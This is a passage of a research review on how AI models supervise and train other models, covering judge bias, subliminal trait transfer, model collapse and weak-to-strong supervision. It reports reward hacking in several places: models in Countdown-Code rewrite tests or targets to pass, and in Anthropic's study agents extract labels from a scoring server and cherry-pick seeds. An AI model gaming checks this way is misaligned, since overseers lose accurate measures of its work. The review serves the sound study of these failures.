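| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series | 2.8% |

The score also depended on what the learner had received from the judge. Leakage was 23.6% when learners trained on a model's answers, but 5.2% when they trained with DPO on its preferences instead. So when the same model supervises and evaluates a learner, the evaluation is less biased if the model only compared answers than if it wrote them.

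The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was −0.1%, which means only that the two judges rated the learners in much the same way. A score near zero doesn't prove that the judges are fair, because both could overrate the same style and this measure would not detect it.

The judges didn't seem to favour their learners by recognising them. When they were asked to identify text from their own learners, they did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier trained to tell which of the three learners had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their source. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

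The simplest way to reduce leakage is to use an unrelated judge, provided that developers know where their training data came from. Developers can also measure the judge's bias on a held-out set and correct for it. On answers that people had already compared, this correction lowered Li and colleagues' measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3, while telling the judge to avoid the bias did not help.

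### Nine judges and two votes

If one judge has blind spots, a panel might cover them. How much it helps depends on ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. A panel of n judges is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With ρ = 0 this is n, and with ρ = 1 it is a single vote, however many judges there are.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation ρ among nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

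A majority vote of the nine models matched the majority human label on 72.0% of items, and the best single model matched it on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be.

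People also disagree about many of these sentences, and unclear items could lead the models to make mistakes together. Kohli therefore repeated the test on RewardBench, where every item has a definite answer. The panel's accuracy rose to 92.7%, but it was still worth only 1.99 votes. The best single judge was more accurate than the panel, at 95.5%.

Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini (0.60), come from different companies, and a panel with the best judge from each family was worth only 1.93 votes. An unrelated judge did remove most of the bias in the leakage results, but that study measured something different. A preference for a certain style seems to be specific to one family of models, while mistakes about what a sentence implies are common to many families.

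Having the judges reason in writing raised the correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy helped little, since weighting can't supply a judgment that none of the models made. Kohli estimated that groups of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, assuming that annotators are interchangeable. Nobody in this study trained a learner against the panel, so it is unknown how much a panel slows reward hacking. A panel should average out an error peculiar to one judge, but a learner could still exploit an error that most judges share.

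The most reliable remedy is to give the judge information from outside the models, such as an answer key, a test that runs the code, or a human label. A judge that compares an answer with a reference needs no knowledge of the subject, so its errors about the subject have less effect.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Supervisors often write training data as well as judge it, and learners can acquire traits from this data that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model an instruction saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction. When asked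 for its favourite animal, the student may then answer "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

In Cloud's experiments this worked when teacher and student started from the same model, and the theory behind them explains why. Let the student have parameters θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that produced the trait. Near θ, their outputs on any input differ by about GΔ, where G is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student by ηGᵀGΔ, where η is the learning rate. The part of this movement that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

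$$\Delta^\top(\eta\,G^\top G\,\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert G\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to it. The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters from the teacher, because Δ then has no particular meaning for the student. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the argument establishes the direction of the effect but not its size.

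Newer experiments show that a shared starting point helps but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on numbers from biased teachers, and control students on numbers from unbiased ones. They then counted the students that were more likely than any control to name the chosen animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (points) |
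|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column excludes students that didn't beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is even weaker. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also finds much weaker transfer between models than within one.

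Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's offers less protection in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text that the student wrote. Tang and colleagues passed on a preference for bears this way in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and teachers from the student's own base model had no consistent advantage. The student's text never mentioned bears, but the teacher gave a probability to every possible next token, including "bear". In a version of the training that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out 43 animal names sharply reduced transfer, though some remained when teacher and student shared a base model.

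It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Tang's group worked mostly with a model of 160 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and with harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model and leaves its original parameters unchanged, and found that transfer peaked at a certain add-on size and disappeared when they trained every parameter. Transfer also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained every parameter of their small model, so avoiding LoRA isn't a dependable defence.

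Filtering the text can't remove a signal that no single example contains. In the Pythia models, random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's still carried 40–92% of the effect. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, change the student's parameters instead. They train on datasets for several tasks, all from the same teacher, and look for the parameter change that every dataset produces, since the teacher's trait is common to all of them. Removing that change suppressed the animal preferences with almost no loss in task performance, and the researchers didn't need to know beforehand which trait to look for. It is harder to say whether the method works as well in a large model on a trait that developers would worry about.

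### Inherited cheating

A teacher can also pass on a flaw that is visible in its text if nobody checks for it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model works with two files, one with the problem and one with the test. It can solve the problem, or it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that everything passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem.

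The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning on the proxy reward alone, and two learned to cheat. The researchers then prepared the other six by fine-tuning them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. Following common practice, they had kept every solution that passed the test. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and 1.2% of the solutions, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

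After fine-tuning, the six models still almost never cheated, so all of them would have passed a check for cheating at that point. Reinforcement learning then brought out cheating in some of them. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80–90% of rollouts at their peak, two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

The share of cheats in a dataset seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the dataset at 2,000 solutions and made 5% of them cheats. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two models that had stayed below 20%, cheated about 80% of the time after seeing only 100 cheating examples. The clean examples in the larger dataset had presumably weakened the effect of the cheats, though the smaller dataset also gave the model less practice at solving the problem honestly.

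Qwen2.5-7B also copied the teacher's way of cheating, almost always rewriting the test. A smaller model that had learned to cheat without a teacher always changed the target instead. Qwen2.5-7B's cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the share of its passing solutions that a monitoring model marked as cheats rose from 3% to 38%. The monitor's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, so the exact figures are less certain than the increase.

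Filtering training examples by their true reward stopped the cheating from passing to the next model. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero, and the model reached a true reward of about 0.78, the highest of any condition. They tested this on one model and one task. Filtering also requires a correct checker, but it only has to check a fixed set of examples once, which takes much less work than checking every rollout during training.

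Penalising cheating during reinforcement learning also worked, and here it needed only a program that detected changes to the files. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests stopped the cheating but also hurt honest performance. With the strictest wording, the true reward fell to zero.

### Model collapse

When models train on the output of earlier models, errors can build up from one generation to the next. In the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on the previous one's output. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced an ever narrower range of text.

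Chance alone can make a rare method disappear as models learn from each other's answers. Suppose 1% of the original answers use an unusual method, and each new model learns from 200 answers sampled from the previous model. There is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that the first sample contains no example of the method, and once the method is gone, no later model can learn it from the data. Larger samples slow this loss but don't stop it.

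Consistent errors build up faster. Suppose each round of training shifts some property of the text, such as the average length of an answer, by an amount b. After ten generations the shift is 10b, and it goes on growing. If a share m of every training set is fresh human text, the shift after k + 1 generations is

$$d_{k+1} = (1-m)\,d_k + b$$

which levels off at b/m. With 10% human text, the shift reaches 6.5b after ten generations and never exceeds 10b. Mixing in real data therefore stops the growth but doesn't undo the bias.

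Developers can also keep the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) responded to the warnings about collapse by adding each generation's output to the original data. They proved for linear regression that the error then stays bounded, and they saw no collapse in small language models. Their proof concerns random errors. In the example above, a consistent shift would still grow under their scheme, but slowly, reaching 2.9b after ten generations.

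Verification is another way to bring in outside information. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, keeping only the accepted answers triples the odds that an answer in the training data is right. A model that reproduces those answers perfectly would go from 60% accuracy to 82% in one generation and 93% in two. But this selection also amplifies any other trait that the verifier accepts more often. If it accepts answers with some verbal habit 10% more often than others, the odds of that habit grow by 10% per generation, or 2.6-fold in ten.

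### A quirk that outlived its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a habit in released products. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, mostly among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of the word, so it used "goblin" about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

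OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI had applied the reward only to Nerdy responses, yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which the reward made the words more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts became fine-tuning data, and that data made later models more likely to use the words. Its researchers did find many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

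OpenAI's account of its own models doesn't include a controlled experiment that removes one link at a time, but the timing supports it. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex, it had to add an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

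## What happens when a model supervises itself or learns alongside its supervisor?

A fixed supervisor becomes less accurate as its learner changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. They add that the verifier mentioned earlier, which caught fewer wrong answers from stronger models, rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. Once a learner has mastered the easy problems, it can learn only from the hard ones, where this verifier would reject about half of its correct answers.

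Developers have tried two ways of keeping the supervisor up to date. They can have the learner judge its own answers, so that the judge changes whenever the learner does, or they can keep training a separate supervisor on the learner's latest answers. Both methods work for a while, and how long seems to depend on how much information enters from outside the models.

### Models that judge their own answers

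In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model writes answers to instructions and then scores them itself, following a judging prompt. The scores are used to form preference pairs from the answers, DPO trains the model on those pairs, and the new model repeats the process. Over successive rounds, the model got better at both following instructions and scoring answers. The paper calls this "a kind of virtuous circle", but says the improvement probably saturates in realistic settings.

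*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a follow-up from the same year, attributed the levelling-off to training that improved the model's answers but didn't target its judging. Its method also had the model judge its own judgments and train on the results. This can make the scoring more consistent, but the same model still makes every judgment.

The simplest mathematical version makes the limitation plain. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which sets out theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, uses the model's own log-probability as the reward:

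$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

If the model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, their rewards are −0.51 and −0.92. The first answer gets the higher reward whether or not it is correct, so training helps only where the model's confidence reliably indicates which answers are correct.

### Training a proof writer and its verifier together

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek alternately trained a supervisor and a learner. The learner wrote mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A proof often has no final number to check, and existing models tended to declare flawed proofs valid.

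The researchers first collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict its grade. If the experts' grade is s and the verifier predicts s′, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

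The verifier can still earn this reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right grade and inventing the flaw, much as CriticGPT reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms too, and used those grades to train a second verifier, the *meta-verifier*. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the grade. Its score multiplies the first verifier's reward, so a correct grade with an invented reason now earns little or nothing. The average quality of the criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted grades stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also helped set the reward, some of the increase may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

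The next step was to train the generator, the model that writes the proofs. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and check it in a single response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They decided to reward honest self-assessment:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,q\,(1-|s'-s|)$$

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade that the generator gives itself, and q is the meta-verifier's score for the generator's self-criticism. A reply in the wrong format earns nothing. With q = 1, the rewards are:

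| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets more reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for denying it, and much more for fixing it. It therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples. To produce them, the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported problem several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If no run found a genuine problem, the proof got a grade of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training,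 this procedure replaced human grading, and in spot checks its grades agreed well with expert opinion.

Repeated readings help the verifier catch flaws that it sometimes notices. If it has a 20% chance of finding a flaw in one reading and the readings are independent, it has an 83% chance of finding the flaw in eight readings and a 99.9% chance in 32. But more readings don't help with a flaw that the verifier always misses. A proof with such a flaw gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it. The generator probably misses some of the same flaws, because each round's generator starts as a copy of the verifier.

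Human experts graded the finished model's competition proofs, so these results don't depend on DeepSeek's own verifier:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 compares with 90 for the best human entrant. The model used a lot of computing time. For each problem it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, 4,096 in all, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the generator typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the self-assessments are informative. It's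 less clear how much joint training contributed, because Shao and colleagues don't compare these results with those of a generator trained against a fixed verifier.

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranks its own answers to open-ended requests against written rubrics. Moonshot keeps updating the model as a critic using tasks that a program can check, which requires fewer expert grades than DeepSeek's method. But DeepSeek's experts graded the same kind of work that its verifier had to judge, while Kimi K2's critic has to apply what it learns from checkable tasks to requests such as creative writing. Learning to recognise a wrong calculation may not make it better at recognising a dull story.

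### Majority votes as rewards

A learner can also generate rewards without writing any judgments. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, it answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Each response that gives this answer gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The researchers trained on each benchmark's own questions, without the answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, but they warn that the model may have seen the test's problems before.

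At the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose that the correct answer to a question is 15, and the learner makes eight attempts:

| Stage | Answers | Label | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12, 12, 5, 7, 9, 15, 20, 31 | 12 | 5 of 8 |
| Later | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 9, 15 | 12 | 1 of 8 |

In the early group, two wrong answers get a reward and the right one doesn't. The other five are wrong and don't match the label, so they correctly get 0. The more scattered the wrong answers are, the more of the rewards are correct.

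That makes 92% less impressive than it sounds. When the label is right, every reward is right, so rewards on the questions with wrong labels must average about 87% correct, since 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 = 0.92. Yet those wrong labels are the learner's own mistakes, like the ones Zhu and Kang used, so J can't be positive. In the early group it is about −0.29. Any direct progress towards right answers must come from the 37% of questions whose labels are right.

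In the later group, as the learner becomes more confident in a wrong answer, the rewards get worse and the correct answer may disappear from the rollouts altogether. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Gupta and Joshi report that, during training, three models lost 21.6% of the problems and newly solved only 0.7%, while the average success rate on single attempts stayed flat or rose. The average can rise despite such losses. If the success rate on one problem goes from 60% to 100% and on another from 30% to 0%, the average rises from 45% to 50%, although the learner can no longer solve the second problem.

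In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed when trained on majority votes, eventually answering "1" to nearly every problem. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer was 1. The paper's own method leaves the tokens of the final answer out of the update, so the vote can't reinforce them directly. Such safeguards delay a collapse, but they can't correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

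### Why self-generated rewards collapse

The general explanation comes from He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Suppose the majority answer has probability p. Fully optimising the learner against that answer, with β as the price of drift from its current state, would change the probability to

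$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With β = 1, an answer with a 40% probability would rise to 64% in the first round, 83% in the second and 93% in the third. Real updates make only part of this change each time. But if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is right.

He and colleagues call this *sharpening*, because training strengthens the model's existing preferences. It can help up to a point. If a learner is right on 40% of single attempts, but its most common answer across many attempts is right on 60% of problems, sharpening can raise its single-attempt accuracy to 60%. Accuracy can't go higher unless training on one problem changes the learner's answers to others.

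The same analysis covers rewards based on confidence. *Self-certainty*, for example, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five such rewards, including majority voting, and accuracy rose and then fell with each. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The model deteriorated more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

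Letting the supervisor change with the learner doesn't prevent the learner from exploiting it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a learner exploited a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the learner held up for 150 steps. But longer runs in other studies collapsed.

Training is less likely to collapse when it uses few problems. With the same 600 updates, He et al. saw collapse when training on 512 or more problems, but not on 32 or 128. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After training on 32 problems, the model's divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half as much as after training on 512. This may be why majority voting works on small benchmarks and fails on large training sets.

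Training helped even when the majority answer was wrong on almost all of the 32 problems. The learner became more confident in those wrong answers, yet its scores on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 math competitions improved. Greater confidence on one problem seems to carry over to others, where the model's preferred answer may be right. A higher test score is therefore weak evidence that the rewards taught the learner correct answers.

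The timing of the collapse can at least indicate how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to fall below 1% reward accuracy gained more from that training. The test needs no answer key, and it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training every model with true answers.

### How much outside checking is enough?

A model can sometimes supervise itself successfully when checking is much easier than solving. In a study by He and colleagues, a model learning to solve Countdown number puzzles checked its own expressions. The accuracy of its verdicts dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered while the true reward kept rising. A version trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, but the base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

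Most problems can't be checked so easily, but a developer can add an outside verifier at a few points. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes a vote over the rollouts' answers and checks only the winning one. The system translates the problem and answer into Lean, a language for formal proofs, and tries to prove the answer correct. If it succeeds, the rollouts with that answer get a reward. Checking one answer per group takes far less computation than checking every distinct answer.

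The proof checker isn't perfect, mainly because the translation can go wrong. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, against 75.9% for a language-model judge. It accepted 88.0% of right answers and the judge 96.1%. The table gives average scores over nine tests of mathematics, code and general ability:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
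| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Language-model judge | 34.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| Proof check, no reward without a proof | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Proof check with fallback reward | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| True answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

When no proof succeeds, the fallback ignores the majority answer and rewards the remaining rollouts for agreeing with one another. Suppose four of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 15, and the others answer 9 and 20. If the system can't prove 12, under the paper's settings the two 15s get advantages of about +1.46, the 9 and the 20 get about −1.37, and the four 12s get about −0.04. This trains the learner toward the second most common answer, which helps if 15 is right but reinforces a different mistake if it isn't.

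Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer when the proof failed. The averages fell to 28.3% for the smallest model and 34.2% for the largest, which they take as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse. But as they describe it, this version rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, just as plain majority voting does. The two should perform alike, yet they differ by 4.4 and 7.3 points. Chance or some difference in set-up must explain that gap, which is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table. The proof check may well help, but these runs don't measure its benefit precisely.

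A developer can instead buy true answers for some of the problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, had a budget for 20% of them. Their method, CARE, looks for problems where a wrong majority label would distort training most. It measures this as the distance between two lists of advantages, one computed with the true answer and one with the majority label:

$$s=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$$

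The distance is 5.0 if 15 is the right answer in the group above, and 2.8 if none of the eight answers is right. In both cases, a true answer stops the learner from reinforcing 12. It helps more in the first case because it also lets the learner reinforce 15.

Nobody can calculate this distance before buying the answer, so CARE trains small classifiers to predict it from the rollouts, using the answers bought so far. It keeps the majority labels that look reliable, buys answers for the doubtful problems with the largest predicted distances, and drops the other doubtful problems. The researchers tested it with about 17,000 training problems and six mathematics tests:

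| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority labels for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, with true answers for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE closed 88% of the gap between training on majority labels and training on true answers for the largest model, 71% for the smallest and 56% for the one in between. Buying answers for a random 20% of the problems closed almost none of it. Some of this difference comes from dropping bad labels, since the learner did better when Wang and colleagues trained it on that random 20% alone than when they added majority labels for the rest. The choice of which answers to buy also matters, because CARE did worse when it bought answers for a random selection of the doubtful problems.

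Outside evidence can help even when it is unreliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool-based check to the majority vote. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25–39% of the answers its verifier accepted were right. They also report that giving those answers more weight still beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. If 10% of a learner's answers to a hard problem are right and 30% of the accepted ones are, an accepted answer is three times as likely to be right as an average one, which can be enough to change which answer wins the vote. Discarding every answer the verifier rejected made results worse, presumably because many of them were right.

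## Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

Answer keys and proof checkers exist for only some tasks. On the rest, a developer depends on the supervisor's own judgment, which becomes a problem once the learner is better at the task than any person or model available to supervise it. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. A milder version of the problem arises whenever a developer uses an older model to train its successor.

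### When checking is easier than solving

The usual argument that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one is that checking an answer can take much less skill than finding it. Factorising 8,633 by hand takes a lot of trial division, but one multiplication confirms that it equals 89 × 97. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factorisation as an example, but its experiments show that the advantage can disappear on hard problems. In these experiments, 15 language models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 without seeing the correct answers.

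The verifiers often checked a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results, which works only if they solve it correctly. When they rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own answer. On hard mathematics, accuracy averaged over right and wrong solutions levelled off at about 65%, even for verifiers that were much better at solving problems. Guessing would give 50%. On hard verbal reasoning, the verifiers did worse than guessing.

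Multiplying the factors is a good way to check a factorisation because it is a different and easier procedure than finding them. A verifier without such a procedure must solve the problem again, so seeing a proposed answer helps it little.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A supervisor that can't check everything may still be good enough if the learner already has the needed ability and only has to be shown which ability to use. Burns's group at OpenAI tested this with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

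They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

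If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model is right 70% of the time when trained on the small model's labels, and the large model is right 80% of the time when trained on correct labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.5. If the large model copied the small model perfectly, its PGR would be 0.

To do better than its supervisor, the learner has to disagree with some of the labels it trained on. Suppose the supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. The learner agrees with the supervisor on 55 of those 60 and disagrees on 15 of the 40 the supervisor got wrong. The learner then has 70 right answers, but it has also copied 25 mistakes and agrees with the supervisor 80% of the time. Burns and colleagues also found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

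| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest learners | Rewarding confidence in the learner's own predictions: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% at some small gaps | Using models of intermediate size, each training the next |
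| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training first on the text of the replies, without the preferences: 10–20 points more |

The last task matters most for the arrangements described so far because it produces reward models, but it was also the least successful. The researchers measured only the reward models' accuracy. They didn't train another model against them, so the experiment can't show whether a learner would exploit the remaining errors.

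More training on weak labels can also reduce accuracy. When the gap between the models was large, the learner's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR on the preference task and 15 on the language questions, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the learner shouldn't train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

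Surprisingly, larger learners copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to imitate. Burns and colleagues note two ways the experiment may be easier than the future problem of humans supervising models more capable than themselves. A model trained on vast amounts of human text may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so may copy more of them. The large models had also probably seen human-level answers to similar questions in pretraining, which would make their abilities easier to draw out.

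### Nine AI researchers and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI models find better methods for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the learner was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on predicting preferences between chat replies. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. They could run experiments, share findings on a forum and submit predictions to a server that returned a score. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

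*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the full account and explains how several of the methods work. One that scored 0.93 finds a pattern of activity inside the learner that seems to separate true from false, then trains the learner mainly on examples where this pattern agrees with the supervisor's label. This uses the learner's existing knowledge to filter out some of the supervisor's mistakes, so the learner must already know a good deal about the task. Anthropic tried the two best methods on new tasks, and the top one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied on the untrained learner's own predictions, which were much poorer on code.

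The agents also tried to get a high score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the learner to choose it, ignoring the supervisor altogether.
- On code, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the program against tests.
- Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score went up.
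- Some tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even a legitimate method had many chances to fit the test. This may account for some of the 0.97. The scores on mathematics and code are better evidence, because the researchers allowed only the settings to be retuned there, not the methods.

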